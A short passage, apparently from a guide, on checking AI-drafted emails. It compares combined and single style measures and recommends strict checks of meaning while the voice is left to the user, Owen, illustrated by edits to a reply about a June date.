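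Combining measures makes sense when they all assess the same thing. Jangra and colleagues found that a majority vote among five simple measures of style was right 77.4 per cent of the time across their tests, compared with 73.3 per cent for the best single measure. But whether an email sounds like Owen is a separate question from whether it refuses the June date. Even measures meant to assess the same thing can disagree. In Sawant's study, the correlations between the embedding scores, the judge's trait scores and a count of common function words were all below 0.07.

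A better rule is to require every check of meaning to pass and leave the voice to Owen. Here the agent should put "twice" back and delete "as it stands", which it can do without asking him. It should then ask whether he wants to promise Helen a new date. If he does, he can add that promise to the permitted commitments, and "Leave it with me" can stay.
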